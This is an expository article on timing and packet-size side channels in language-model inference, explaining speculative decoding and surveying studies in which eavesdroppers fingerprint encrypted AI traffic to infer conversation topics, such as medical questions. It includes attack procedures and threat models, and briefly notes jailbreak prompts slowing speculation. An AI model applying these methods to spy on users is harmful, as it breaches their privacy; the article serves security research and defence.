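# Timing Leaks from Speculative Decoding and Adaptive Computation in AI Inference

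## How can the speed of an encrypted answer reveal its content?

In computer security, a side channel is an observable by-product of a computation that carries information about secret data. The classic example is how long the computation takes, and another is the size of the encrypted messages it produces. AI services have side channels too. Many techniques that make a language model cheaper to run do less work when the next piece of text is easy to predict, so the pace of an answer depends on its words. Someone who can time the answer but cannot read it may be able to work out what the conversation is about.

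Carlini and Nasr built the first attacks of this kind in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (2024). Timing attacks on ordinary software are hard because the differences in timing are often only microseconds. A large language model can take a sizeable fraction of a second to produce a single word, and differences on that scale remain measurable over the internet.

### How a model produces an answer

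Language models process text as tokens, each a word or part of one. In the example "I have an itchy rash", from *What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024), each of the five words is one token, but "tokenize" might split into "token" and "ize". Spaces often belong to the token that follows them, and punctuation marks usually get their own tokens. The major vendors' splitting rules are public, so an attacker can split text exactly as they do.

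The model computes a probability for each possible next token, $\Pr(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$, based on the prompt and everything written so far. The server picks one, appends it to the text and starts again. Generation is slow because work on one token cannot begin until the previous token exists. However, the model can score a run of existing tokens in parallel, in far less time than it would need to write them. Several of the speedups discussed here rely on this difference.

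Serving a request has two phases. In the first, which engineers call prefill, the machine processes the whole prompt at once and produces the first token of the answer. In the second, decode, it generates the remaining tokens one after another. Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, accordingly break down the delay that a user experiences for an answer of $N$ tokens as

$$\text{total time} = \text{TTFT} + \sum_{i=2}^{N} \text{ITL}_i$$

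Here TTFT is the time to first token, the delay between sending the request and receiving the first piece of the answer, and $\text{ITL}_i$ is the gap just before token $i$. The time to first token includes waiting as well as work. As *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture* (2026) points out, a request stuck in a queue shows a long one even if the engine handles it quickly once its turn comes. The average of the later gaps is the time per output token:

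$$\text{TPOT} = \frac{\text{arrival of last token} - \text{arrival of first token}}{N - 1}$$

In an example from *Disaggregated LLM Inference in Space* (2026), a time per output token of 10 milliseconds gives one user 100 tokens per second. Typical chat targets are slower, and *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) puts them at half a second to two seconds for the first token and 50 to 100 milliseconds for each token after it. At that pace, a 300-token answer takes about 15 to 30 seconds to arrive, which gives an observer a long time to watch it.

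Reasoning models generate hidden thinking tokens before the visible answer. This hidden text is often 10 to 100 times as long as the answer, according to *PowerSlider* (2026), and all of it adds to the wait for the first visible token.

Most chat services stream their answers, sending tokens as the model generates them so that the user can start reading early. This gives an eavesdropper hundreds of separate arrival times to measure, instead of the single duration they could measure if the server sent the complete answer at once. An average, such as the time per output token, loses most of this information, because a steady stream and one with bursts and pauses can have the same average. Attackers therefore keep the whole sequence of times, sizes or token counts for a response, called its trace.

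### What encryption leaves visible

The encryption on these connections is nearly always TLS, the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser. TLS is designed to stop anyone on the network from reading or altering the content, but not to hide the pattern of the traffic. In *RFC 9846* (2026), the current text of the TLS 1.3 standard, Rescorla notes that an observer can analyse the length and timing of encrypted packets, and that this is especially easy when there are few possible messages to tell apart, as with a video server that holds a fixed catalogue. An application can choose to add padding, dummy bytes that disguise how much real content a message contains, but Rescorla warns that robust protection will probably add both delay and extra traffic.

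How much does the size of an encrypted message give away? Nearly everything there is to know about the size of the original. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, write the relation for modern TLS as

$$\text{size(ciphertext)} = \text{size(plaintext)} + C$$

where $C$ is a small constant. No cipher has to break for this to be useful. Weiss and colleagues used it to read off the number of characters in each token and to reconstruct parts of answers from those lengths, a separate leak that comes from size alone and would exist on a server with no adaptive speedups at all.

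### When a speedup leaks

Some techniques speed up a model about equally for every input. Quantization stores and computes the model's numbers at lower precision. FlashAttention changes how the hardware moves data in and out of memory during attention, the step in which the model relates tokens to one another. Carlini and Nasr class both as independent of the data, along with distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. Quantization speeds up answers to medical and coding questions by much the same factor, so an observer learns nothing new from the speedup.

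With adaptive computation, the amount of work depends on the particular input or output. The idea is that "1 + 2 =" is easier to continue than "log(53.5) =" and should take less computation. Speculative decoding guesses several tokens with little computation and has the main model check them in one pass. Early exit stops the network at an intermediate layer once its prediction is confident enough. As Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, such methods replace a fixed amount of computation with a variable amount whose average is below its maximum. Most of their survey covers attackers who slow a system down by pushing it toward that maximum. They rightly treat timing leaks separately, since an eavesdropper doesn't need to slow anything down.

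The condition for a leak is simple to write. Let $S$ be the secret, for instance the topic of a conversation, and let $O$ be whatever the attacker observes. There is a leak if, for some two values $a$ and $b$ of the secret,

$$P(O \mid S = a) \neq P(O \mid S = b)$$

Carlini and Nasr express the same idea as a game. A user flips a coin and, depending on the result, sends a message that has some property or one that lacks it. The observer sees only the times at which pieces of the reply arrive, and the attack succeeds if the observer can guess the coin with probability greater than 1/2. The two formulations are linked by a standard result in statistics, which gives the success rate of the best possible guesser:

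$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4} \sum_{o} \left| P(o \mid a) - P(o \mid b) \right|$$

The sum ranges from 0, when the two distributions are identical and the guesser can do no better than a coin toss, to 2, when they don't overlap and the guesser is always right.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a gap between tokens is short 70 percent of the time when the topic is $a$ and 50 percent of the time when it is $b$. From one gap, the best guesser is right 60 percent of the time. With 100 gaps from an answer, if they were independent, a guesser who counted the short ones and chose $a$ whenever there were more than 60 would be right about 98 percent of the time. Real gaps are not independent, so the true gain is smaller, but many gaps together can still reveal the topic of a conversation even when each one depends on it only weakly.

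Equal average times do not prevent the leak. Two prompts may take the same total time but have their fast stretches in different places, so the distributions of their timing traces differ even when the distributions of their durations match. Random delay from a busy server or network makes the trace distributions overlap more, which makes the attack harder but seldom impossible. A uniform speedup, such as quantization, adds no new dependence of timing on content, but it leaves the existing one in place. A quantized model still writes longer answers to some questions than to others, and an observer can still detect the difference in length.

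### The same pattern in time and in bytes

When a speculative decoder accepts four tokens at once, the server may send them in a single packet, which will be larger than usual, or in four packets in quick succession, with a longer pause before the next batch. Either way, an observer can tell that the decoder's guesses were good. Only the second case is a timing leak, since the first leaks information through packet size, but the same speedup causes both, and a defence against one can easily miss the other.

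In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) mainly measure packet sizes. In a sample response, they found a correlation of 0.747 between the size of a packet and the number of tokens the decoder had produced in that iteration, or round of guessing and checking. The correlation is far from perfect, but an attacker does not need exact token counts. Packet size also has a practical advantage over timing because a crowded network delays a packet without changing its size.

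Sometimes an attacker needs both packet sizes and timing. A network observer sees packets, not tokens, and a server may bundle several tokens into one packet. When Carlini and Nasr studied Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, the gaps between packets were at first of little use. But the server wrapped each token in about 150 bytes of formatting, so packet sizes fell into clusters, one for each number of tokens inside. From these counts, the researchers could restore the timing of the tokens. However, *NetEcho* (2025) notes that when several tokens share a packet, the observer can recover only the combined length of their text.

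### Who the attacker is

The most familiar attacker is a passive observer, who records packets on the network without changing them. This could be an internet provider, a government, whoever controls a compromised router, or a stranger on the same café Wi-Fi. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, write the resulting trace as $F = \{(t_i, s_i, d_i)\}$, where $t_i$, $s_i$ and $d_i$ are the time, size and direction of each packet. They also assume that the observer can tell where one exchange ends and the next begins, an assumption that could fail in messy real traffic.

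A stronger attacker controls part of the prompt but cannot see any text that the user or the model writes. Carlini and Nasr concede that this sounds contrived, but they give a plausible example. A company sells a research tool that runs on another firm's language model. The company writes the template that surrounds the user's question, but the question stays on the user's device and the replies never reach the company in readable form. The company can still time the replies and make the tool send further requests. It can therefore choose requests whose reply times depend on the secret, rather than wait for a revealing one.

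An attacker can also be an ordinary customer of the same service, with no access to the victim's network. Yan and Zhang describe someone who opens an account, sends requests and times the answers. This can reveal something about other people only if the service shares something between customers, such as a cache of prompt beginnings that the server has already processed. If the attacker's guess matches the start of another customer's recent prompt, the first token comes back sooner. Wei and colleagues consider a customer who instead targets the private collection of text from which some speculative decoders draw their guesses.

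Finally, the attacker may be the cloud operator. Customers with sensitive data can use special hardware or cryptography to keep the operator from looking inside a computation, but the operator still knows when each job starts and stops. *Weaponizing the Exit* (2026) shows that a malicious provider can infer properties of private inputs from latency alone, without access to the inputs, internal states or outputs, though the provider must first supply a doctored model. Another customer whose programs share the same machine, called a co-tenant, is in a similar position but has less control. Neither has to deal with the noise that internet delays add to timing measurements.

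### Matching a trace to a prompt

Nearly all of these attackers use the same procedure, usually called fingerprinting, which comes from older work on identifying the websites people visit over encrypted connections. Before the attack, they send known prompts to the service, record the traces, and train a classifier on them. Then they capture a trace from the victim and use the classifier to find which of the known prompts or topics it most resembles. They need no inside knowledge of the speedup, only access to the same service, which anyone can buy if it is a commercial chatbot.

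The simplest version of the attack in Carlini and Nasr distinguishes between two prompts, one asking for 50 random numbers and the other for the first 50 numbers in order. They sent each prompt 100 times, recorded the gaps between packets, and fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which describes a distribution as a sum of bell curves, to each prompt's recordings. For each new trace of packet gaps, they checked which model fitted better. They requested only 150 tokens of output each time so that the answer's length could not reveal the prompt. Wei and colleagues extended the procedure to 50 medical questions, using 5 to 30 training traces per question and a random forest, a classifier that takes a vote among many decision trees.

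Both are closed-set tests, in which the attacker knows in advance that the victim's prompt is on the list, but people do not usually type from a list. Accuracy can drop steeply when this assumption weakens. For the most exposed speculative decoder Wei and colleagues tested, the classifier identified almost every prompt when it had trained on the exact wording, but at most 40 percent after ChatGPT had rephrased the questions. In a semi-open test, such as telling medical conversations from coding conversations, the wording is new but the topic is still one of two. An open-world test lets the victim talk about anything. McDonald and Bar Or come closer to that than most, with 100 phrasings of a question about the legality of money laundering mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora.

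### What a success rate means

An attacker's accuracy, the share of traces labeled correctly, means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of random guessing. With 50 equally likely prompts, a guess is right 2 percent of the time, so an attack that is right 24 percent of the time is twelve times better than chance. Pouryousef and colleagues identified with 97.7 percent accuracy which of ten models had produced an answer (chance is 10 percent), and with 76.7 percent accuracy which of six kinds of prompt the user had sent (chance is about 17 percent). The 97.7 percent figure is a balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each class so that common classes don't count more than rare ones.

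The accuracy of random guessing also depends on which answers count as correct. In one test, Wei and colleagues accepted any disease whose symptoms resembled those of the right one. This raised the accuracy of random guessing from 2 percent to 6 percent, so 6 percent is the baseline for the attack in that test.

For an attacker who searches for something rare, accuracy is the wrong measure altogether. Such an attacker cares about recall, the share of the target conversations that the classifier catches, and about precision, the share of its alarms that are correct. (The F1 score in many papers is the harmonic mean of the two.) If a fraction $\pi$ of all conversations are targets, $r$ is the recall and $f$ is the rate of false alarms on the rest, then

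$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1 - \pi) f}$$

A classifier that catches 90 percent of targets and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of other conversations has a precision of about 99 percent when half the conversations are targets. If there is one target for every 10,000 other conversations, the same classifier raises roughly 100 false alarms for each target it finds, and its precision falls below 1 percent.

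McDonald and Bar Or, to their credit, report results at that ratio. They project that for 17 of the 28 models they tested, an attacker could catch 5 to 20 percent of the target conversations with 100 percent precision. But 11,716 background questions are limited evidence for that level of precision. Even if all of them had been used as tests and none had set off an alarm, the true rate of false alarms could still be about 1 in 3,900, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, with 20 percent recall, precision would be around 7 percent, and a state screening millions of people would get a list of mostly innocent suspects. An attacker who watches one patient, and already knows that the patient is asking about one of a few diseases, can do a lot of harm with a far weaker classifier.

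## Why does speculative decoding run at a speed that depends on the text?

An ordinary decoder runs the whole model once for each token, however easy the token is to predict. *Looking back at speculative decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks for the square root of 7 and gets the reply "The square root of 7 is 2.646". The 7 in the reply is easy to predict, since a simple program could copy it from the question, but 2.646 takes calculation or memory.

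Speculative decoding saves time on tokens that are easy to guess. A draft model, which takes little compute, guesses the tokens, and the main model, called the target model, checks them. Two teams invented the method independently. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias described it in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022), and Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind described it in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (2023).

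Checking several tokens takes almost the same time as checking one. To produce a single token, the machine has to read all of the model's weights from memory, which can mean about a terabyte of data. A modern chip can do hundreds of arithmetic operations in the time it takes to read one byte, but a language model needs only a few per byte. The processor can use the idle capacity to score several tokens each time it reads the weights.

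### One iteration, step by step

Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the target model gives to token $x$, given the text so far, and let $q(x)$ be the draft model's probability. (Chen and colleagues use the two letters the other way round.) With a draft length of $g$, one iteration goes as follows:

1. The draft model writes $g$ tokens one after another, sampling each from $q$.
2. The target model processes the whole draft in one pass. This gives its own probabilities at $g + 1$ positions, one for each drafted token and one for the position after the last.
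3. Going from left to right, the server accepts each drafted token with probability $\min(1, p(x)/q(x))$. A token always passes if the target gives it at least as much probability as the draft did. If the target gives it half as much, it passes half the time.
4. At the first rejection, the server throws away the rest of the draft and samples a replacement from the probability that the draft model failed to cover, $\max(0, p(x) - q(x))$, rescaled to sum to 1. If all $g$ tokens pass, it samples a bonus token from the last position, which the target has already scored.

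Each iteration therefore yields between 1 and $g + 1$ tokens. In one example from Leviathan and colleagues, a target model with 97 million parameters and a draft model about a sixteenth of that size produced a 38-token sentence about the Nikkei stock index in 9 runs of the target.

### Why the words stay the same and the timing does not

The procedure doesn't tilt the output toward the draft model's preferences. For example, suppose the next word is a film director's first name, and the target model assigns 70 percent to "Steven" and 30 percent to "Quentin", while the draft model assigns them 90 and 10.

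The draft model proposes "Steven" 90 percent of the time, and the server accepts it with probability 7/9, so the server outputs "Steven" 70 percent of the time. In the 20 percent of cases where the server rejects "Steven", it always substitutes "Quentin", the only word to which the draft model gives a lower probability than the target model does. The draft model proposes "Quentin" the other 10 percent of the time, and the server always accepts it. The server therefore outputs "Steven" 70 percent of the time and "Quentin" 30 percent of the time, as the target model would alone.

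The general proof has the same form. The algorithm outputs token $x$ as an accepted guess with probability $\min(p(x), q(x))$ and as a replacement with probability $p(x) - \min(p(x), q(x))$. These probabilities add up to $p(x)$ for any $q$.

The chance that the server accepts a guess, however, does depend on $q$:

$$\beta = \sum_x \min(p(x), q(x))$$

This is the overlap between the two distributions, which is 0.8 in the example. A draft model that matched the target exactly would have an overlap of 1, and one that put all its probability on some third name would have an overlap of 0. The choice of draft model would change the speed of the answer but not the distribution of words. Since $p$ and $q$ both depend on all the text so far, $\beta$ changes from one token to the next, and so does the timing.

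In practice, rounding errors in the hardware can change the words despite the guarantee. In *Speculative Decoding*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) always took the most probable token and still got answers of somewhat different lengths when they changed the draft method or the number of requests processed together. Some operators also give up the guarantee on purpose for speed. *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main serving frameworks support "lossy" versions, which accept guesses that the exact rule would reject.

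### How many tokens an iteration yields

Suppose that every drafted token passes with the same probability $a$, independently of the others. The $i$-th drafted token reaches the user only if it and all the tokens before it pass, which happens with probability $a^i$. The target always supplies one more token, either a replacement or a bonus, so the expected number of tokens per iteration is

$$1 + a + a^2 + \dots + a^g = \frac{1 - a^{g+1}}{1 - a}$$

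With a draft length of 4 and iterations that last 50 milliseconds, including drafting, an acceptance rate of 0.9 would yield about 4.1 tokens per iteration on average, or one every 12 milliseconds. An acceptance rate of 0.5 would yield about 1.9, or one every 26 milliseconds. A 300-token answer would therefore take 3.7 seconds at the higher rate and 7.7 seconds at the lower.

Individual iterations also differ between the two rates. At the higher rate, 66 percent of iterations yield the full five tokens, compared with 6 percent at the lower rate. If both rates were equally likely, an observer who saw a single iteration could identify the rate correctly 80 percent of the time.

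Chen and colleagues found that iterations on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, all took about the same time when the draft length was fixed, but the number of tokens each iteration produced varied. Without speculation, Chinchilla took 14.1 milliseconds per token on any task. With a draft length of 4, it averaged 7.5 milliseconds per token when it summarised news and 5.7 when it wrote code. The researchers suggest that code is faster partly because it contains many stock phrases, such as the opening line of a loop, which a small model can easily guess.

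The independence assumption is only an approximation. Jones, Yuan and Maffeis (2026), in *Speedbumps*, give a more general formula, in which $r_j$ is the probability that the $j$-th drafted token passes if all earlier ones have:

$$1 + \sum_{i=1}^{g} \prod_{j=1}^{i} r_j$$

In one system that Liu and colleagues measured, the acceptance rate fell from 0.92 for the first drafted token to 0.68 for the second and 0.38 for the third. They think this is because the system drafted all three tokens with a single prediction module that was trained mainly to guess the very next token.

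Easy and hard tokens come in stretches, so the assumption that every token has the same independent chance of passing also fails in a way that helps an eavesdropper. A copied line of code passes almost whole, and the new reasoning after it may be slow, so the order of fast and slow iterations carries information about the answer. If the assumption held, the order would carry no information, and an eavesdropper would learn little more from a trace than its average speed.

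### Where the guesses come from

The most direct source of guesses is a separate small model. BiLD, short for Big Little Decoder, uses one with a lossy acceptance rule. The small model keeps writing until its confidence drops below a threshold, and the large model then rolls back any token to which it assigns too low a probability. A guess succeeds when the text is easy enough for a much smaller model to choose the same word as the large model, or one that the large model would accept. A smaller draft model can give a larger speedup even when fewer of its guesses are accepted, because it produces them faster. When Leviathan and colleagues sped up an 11-billion-parameter translation model, a draft model with 77 million parameters had an acceptance rate of 0.75 and made translation 3.4 times as fast, while one with 800 million parameters had a rate of 0.82 but made it only 1.7 times as fast.

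Other methods draft from inside the target model. Medusa adds extra prediction heads, each guessing the token a fixed distance ahead. EAGLE runs a small network on the target's internal features and drafts one token after another. In multi-token prediction, developers train extra prediction heads together with the model from the start. These guesses succeed when the target's internal state already largely determines the next few words. The number of tokens produced per iteration is fairly steady, and Liu and colleagues found that it was typically two to four for EAGLE and its successor EAGLE-3.

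Lookahead decoding keeps a table of short token sequences, or n-grams, and when the first token of a stored sequence comes up again in the answer, it proposes the rest. Prompt lookup, a simpler method, copies whatever followed the same words earlier in the prompt or the answer. Guesses succeed when the text repeats itself, so the yield is usually low but sometimes very high. In tests of prompt lookup, Liu and colleagues saw rare bursts of more than 15 tokens, typically where edited code reused a function template or a variable name. On long reasoning problems, the yield rose as equations and phrases recurred, then fell near the end, probably because the model had started writing its conclusion.

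REST takes its guesses from a store of existing text. It finds the longest stored passage that matches the latest words of the answer and proposes the words that follow it. Wei and colleagues ran it with a store of 120,000 chatbot conversations. A guess succeeds when the answer continues the way the stored text does, so a burst reveals something about the store as well as the answer, and a customer can use bursts to copy the store's contents.

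The draft can be a single chain of tokens or a tree of alternatives, which the target model checks together. Wider trees usually produce more tokens per iteration. For one model solving grade-school maths problems, Liu and colleagues increased the number from 2.25 to 2.92 by replacing a 3-token chain with a 21-token tree.

Jones and colleagues compared several methods on the same target model, Vicuna-13B. The table gives each method's average tokens per iteration at two temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token, and at temperature 0 it always chooses the most probable one.

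| Source of guesses | Maths, temp. 0 | Code, temp. 0 | Summaries, temp. 0 | Maths, temp. 1 | Code, temp. 1 | Summaries, temp. 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate small model | 2.38 | 2.75 | 2.44 | 1.99 | 2.11 | 2.12 |
| Medusa | 2.65 | 2.70 | 2.11 | 2.88 | 2.97 | 2.29 |
| EAGLE | 4.03 | 4.27 | 3.39 | 3.71 | 3.89 | 3.15 |
| EAGLE-3 | 5.93 | 6.36 | 5.68 | 5.37 | 5.78 | 5.26 |
| Prompt lookup | 1.75 | 2.09 | 2.12 | – | – | – |

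At temperature 0, Medusa yields 28 percent more tokens per iteration on code than on summaries, but prompt lookup yields slightly fewer on code, since a summary can reuse phrases from the article. *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding* (2026) found the highest acceptance rate in open-ended chat, although the next token was most uncertain there. It is therefore hard to predict which topics will be fast, but an attacker who has recorded traces from the actual service can measure this directly.

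Some of the largest differences appear with jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's safety rules. With the exact acceptance rule and a pair of Qwen3 models, Zhang and colleagues measured a speedup of 1.81 times on maths and 1.65 on code, but only 1.05 on jailbreak prompts. This is probably because the small model starts to comply where the large one refuses, so the server rejects the small model's guesses. The gap was smaller with a pair of Llama 3 models, which had a speedup of 1.76 on maths and 1.33 on jailbreak prompts.

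### From an iteration to the network

Suppose three iterations, each 50 milliseconds long, yield five tokens, then one, then two. After each iteration, the server converts the new tokens to text and sends the text in encrypted form. If it sends one message per iteration, the observer sees a large packet, a small one and a medium one, about 50 milliseconds apart. If it sends one message per token, the packets come in bursts of five, one and two. Either way, the observer can infer roughly the same trace of 5, 1, 2. The rejected guesses never leave the server, so the trace shows how many guesses passed but not what the guesses were.

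When a server sends each token in its own packet, the observer has to work out which packets came from the same iteration. Wei and colleagues did this for one such server, which ran EAGLE in the cloud more than 1,500 miles from the user. They treated packets that arrived within 55 milliseconds of each other as one iteration and added up their sizes.

Carlini and Nasr found a similar timing pattern in OpenAI's models when they tested random and ordered lists of numbers. The two lists had much the same timing at first. Around the 50th token, the ordered list switched to a delay followed by two very fast tokens, while the timing of the random list stayed the same. We would expect this pattern from a decoder that had begun to produce three tokens per iteration, though the timing alone cannot prove that speculative decoding caused it.

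### How load, temperature and draft length change the trace

A commercial server usually processes a batch of requests together, and new requests join as others finish. *An Interpretable Latency Model for Speculative Decoding in LLM Serving* (2026) points out that the batch size depends on the traffic and the scheduler, so the operator doesn't set it directly. A bigger batch leaves less idle capacity, so checking guesses that fail starts to slow generation. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Liu and colleagues saw EAGLE's speedup on maths problems fall from 1.73 to 1.21 times as the batch size grew from 1 to 128.

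This adds noise to the timing an eavesdropper measures, because how long an iteration takes now depends on other users' requests. The number of drafted tokens accepted still depends only on the models and the text, apart from small rounding effects, so packet sizes remain informative on a busy server, as they do on a crowded network.

Temperature affects the trace in two ways. Above zero, the same prompt produces different text on each run, so recordings of one prompt resemble each other less. Temperature also often changes the acceptance rate. *Acceptance Is Not Speed* (2026) reports that the average accepted length on maths problems fell from 2.58 at temperature 1 to 1.79 at temperature 1.5. In the table above, however, Medusa's yield rises with temperature, probably because at temperature 1 it uses a lenient rule that accepts any token to which the target model assigns a high enough probability.

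An operator can also adjust the draft model's temperature separately from the target model's. *Draft Calibration for Speculative Decoding* (2026) did this with draft lengths of 8 and 9, and for one pair of models chose a draft temperature of 0.4 while keeping the target at 1. With the exact acceptance rule, such a change alters the timing of the answers but not the distribution of their words. An attacker might then have to record all the traces again.

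The effect of an adaptive draft length depends on what it adapts to. *Nightjar* (2025) adjusts it to server load. With one pair of models, drafting three tokens worked well at 15 requests per second, but two worked better at 25. This adds noise because the largest possible burst changes independently of the victim's text. A system like BiLD instead stops drafting when the small model's confidence is low. Each extra guess takes time, so how long an iteration takes also depends on the text, which gives an observer a second signal besides burst size.

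### Who uses speculative decoding

Google has been the most open about using speculative decoding. Leviathan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it had sped up several Google products, including AI Overviews, the generated summaries in Google Search. In May 2026, Google Research's *A New Era of Discovery* credited the speed of Gemini 3.5 Flash to new forms of the technique, including tree-shaped drafts. The same model powers Google's coding tool Antigravity and its developer site AI Studio. Google also offers draft models for its open Gemma 4 models, as its *Speed-up Gemma 4 with Multi-Token Prediction* explains. According to LMSYS's *From research to production* (2025), Google's cloud platform Vertex AI serves open models with EAGLE-3, a form of speculative decoding, and generates text two to three times as fast.

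Besides Google, the chip company Cerebras uses speculative decoding, according to Wei and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues list built-in support for it in vLLM, SGLang, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM and Hugging Face's inference software, so anyone who runs an open model can turn it on.

For OpenAI and Anthropic, the evidence is older and indirect. In 2024, Carlini and Nasr compared how long successive versions of GPT-4 took to write 100 tokens in answer to easy and hard requests. The June 2023 version was equally fast on both, but GPT-4 Turbo, released in April 2024, was twice as fast on easy requests as on hard ones. GPT-4 Turbo almost certainly used some form of adaptive computation, but the measurements do not show which.

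## What can an eavesdropper learn from speculation patterns?

An eavesdropper can use a speculative decoder's trace either to recognise an answer or to guess its subject. Recognising an answer requires an earlier recording of the same text or a very similar one. Guessing the subject of an unfamiliar answer is much harder and depends on more general patterns, such as code being easier to draft than medical advice. The highest success rates come from experiments in which the eavesdropper only had to recognise answers.

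### Recognising a question from a short list

Carlini and Nasr ran their simplest test, telling a request for random numbers from a request for ordered ones, on open models behind an encrypted connection. They used FastChat, a popular serving package, and put the simulated victim on a separate cloud machine. They tried five speedup methods with public code, including ordinary speculative decoding, Medusa, and SpecInfer, which combines guesses from several small draft models. With each method, packet times alone distinguished the two requests almost 100 percent of the time. But these requests are about as easy to tell apart as any two could be, because a draft model can continue a count almost without error but cannot predict random numbers.

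The 50 medical questions that Wei and colleagues used are a harder test. They come from a public collection of medical conversations and include "What causes Shingles?" and "Who is at highest risk for Diabetes?" The researchers ran three decoders on their own machines: REST with the 7-billion-parameter model Vicuna, lookahead decoding with the much smaller TinyLlama, and BiLD with TinyLlama drafting for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They trained the classifier on packet sizes, then tested it on five new traces of each question, 250 in all.

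Before training anything, they checked whether a question produces a repeatable pattern. They recorded two traces of each question with lookahead decoding and compared the traces by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sequences have the same shape. Traces of the same question scored between 0.9 and 1, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for traces of different questions.

The table gives the best accuracy for each decoder at temperature 0.8 in four tests, which differ in how much the attacker knew beforehand.

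| What the attacker trained on | REST | Lookahead | BiLD | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact questions | 99.6% | 68% | 52% | 2% |
| The exact questions, all with the same opening words | 100% | 70.8% | 77.6% | 2% |
| The same questions in other words | 40% | 18.8% | 20% | 2% |
| A separate list of diseases (similar symptoms count as correct) | 36% | 23% | 24% | 6% |

Temperature matters a great deal for two of the decoders. On the exact questions, lookahead decoding went from 91.6 percent at temperature 0.3 to 61.2 percent at temperature 1, and BiLD from about 74 percent to about 34 percent. REST stayed above 99 percent throughout. (Wei and colleagues' abstract credits the attack on BiLD with 95.2 percent at temperature 0.3, but this figure comes from the easier test in which all questions open with the same words.)

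Recordings of the same prompt resemble each other less at higher temperatures, and the differences build up quickly because one different word can change everything after it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each token has a 99.9 percent chance of matching the recording if all earlier tokens matched. Two runs would then share their first 100 tokens about 90 percent of the time. With a 99 percent chance per token, that falls to 37 percent. Even a small early change can make two traces look very different, because Wei and colleagues index each trace by iteration number, so one extra iteration near the start shifts every later packet.

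Wei and colleagues think that REST resists this because it draws its guesses from a fixed store of conversations, so more of them pass verification and the pattern is more stable. That is plausible, but the three decoders also ran with different models, so the decoding method alone does not explain the differences between them.

### Does the trace carry the meaning of an answer?

In the second test, every question began "What are the symptoms of", and accuracy did not fall. This rules out the possibility that the classifier had merely learned to tell questions about causes from questions about risk. Wei and colleagues conclude that the attack picks up the meaning of the prompt and the response, not the structure of the prompt, but I don't think that follows from the result.

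A model that gets the same question twice writes much the same answer both times. A classifier can therefore tell answers about measles from answers about mumps by recognizing answers that recur, without detecting anything that different answers about the same disease have in common.

Rephrasing the questions is a better test of this. ChatGPT turned "What causes Boil?" into "What are the main causes of a boil?", which asks for the same information. Yet with every decoder, the classifier correctly identified at least 60% fewer questions after rephrasing. Most of its success on the exact questions therefore came from having recorded answers to the same wording. Its accuracy on the rephrased questions was still 9 to 20 times better than chance, but some of that may also be recognition, because answers to two versions of a question can share whole phrases.

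The results for rephrased questions are imprecise because the test used only 50 of them, and five runs of the same question are not independent tests. If each question counts once, the 40 percent for REST has a margin of error of about ±14 percentage points.

A determined attacker could probably do better than 40 percent. In this test, unlike the others, accuracy rose somewhat with temperature. Wei and colleagues explain that at low temperatures the training traces are so alike that the classifier learns details peculiar to them, while more varied traces make it learn more general patterns. They trained on only one phrasing of each question. If their explanation is right, an attacker should get better results by recording many phrasings, as McDonald and Bar Or did for money laundering.

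In the last test, the attacker did not know which diseases the patients would ask about. GPT-4o listed 50 common diseases, and the classifier trained on a question about the symptoms of each. It then labeled the original 50 questions, and a guess counted as correct if a language model judged that the guessed disease and the actual one had similar symptoms. Accuracy was 35 to 36 percent for REST and 23 to 25 percent for the other two decoders, and it hardly changed with temperature.

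The 6 percent baseline is too low, which overstates the attack's advantage. A few diseases on the training list share symptoms with five or six of the diseases in the test, so always guessing one of them, without looking at the traces, would be right 10 to 12 percent of the time. The two lists also share the question "What are the symptoms of Common cold?" word for word, and both have symptom questions about heart failure, coronary disease and athlete's foot under slightly different names. These four questions could raise the attack's accuracy by up to 8 percentage points. Even then, the attack on REST would still clearly beat the baseline, but the margin for lookahead decoding and BiLD would shrink to a few points, which is too little to rely on with 50 questions.

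### Guessing the topic of a new conversation

Carlini and Nasr tested whether the classifier could identify the topic of conversations it had never seen. A simulated user either described symptoms and asked for medical advice or described a programming task and asked for help. ChatGPT then played the user for eight more rounds, giving each conversation nine answers to time. By the end, the attack identified the right topic in 89.5 to 99.8 percent of conversations, depending on the speedup, against 50 percent by chance.

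Long conversations help the attacker because weak evidence adds up across answers, as it does across the gaps within one answer. If nine independent answers each pointed to the right topic 70 percent of the time, a majority vote would be right 90 percent of the time. At 88 percent per answer, it would be right 99.8 percent of the time.

Since the wording was new, recognizing repeated answers cannot explain much of this result, so the trace does carry some information about the kind of text. But code and medical advice are very different, and an attacker who can tell them apart may be unable to tell text about diabetes from text about depression. Answer length may also have helped the attacker, because Carlini and Nasr mention their 150-token limit only for the test with two prompts. They also warn against using these results to rank the speedups, since several speedups required different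 underlying models.

For finer topics, the best evidence comes from *NetEcho*, which tested speculative decoding with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on vLLM. The medical prompts gave a patient's details and asked which disease on a list fitted best, and the legal prompts contained clauses from contracts. Each set had ten topics, so random guessing would be right 10 percent of the time. The researchers collected about 5,000 traces and trained a neural network on most of them. Using only the number of tokens in each burst, the network identified the disease 77 to 78 percent of the time and the type of legal clause 61 to 65 percent of the time.

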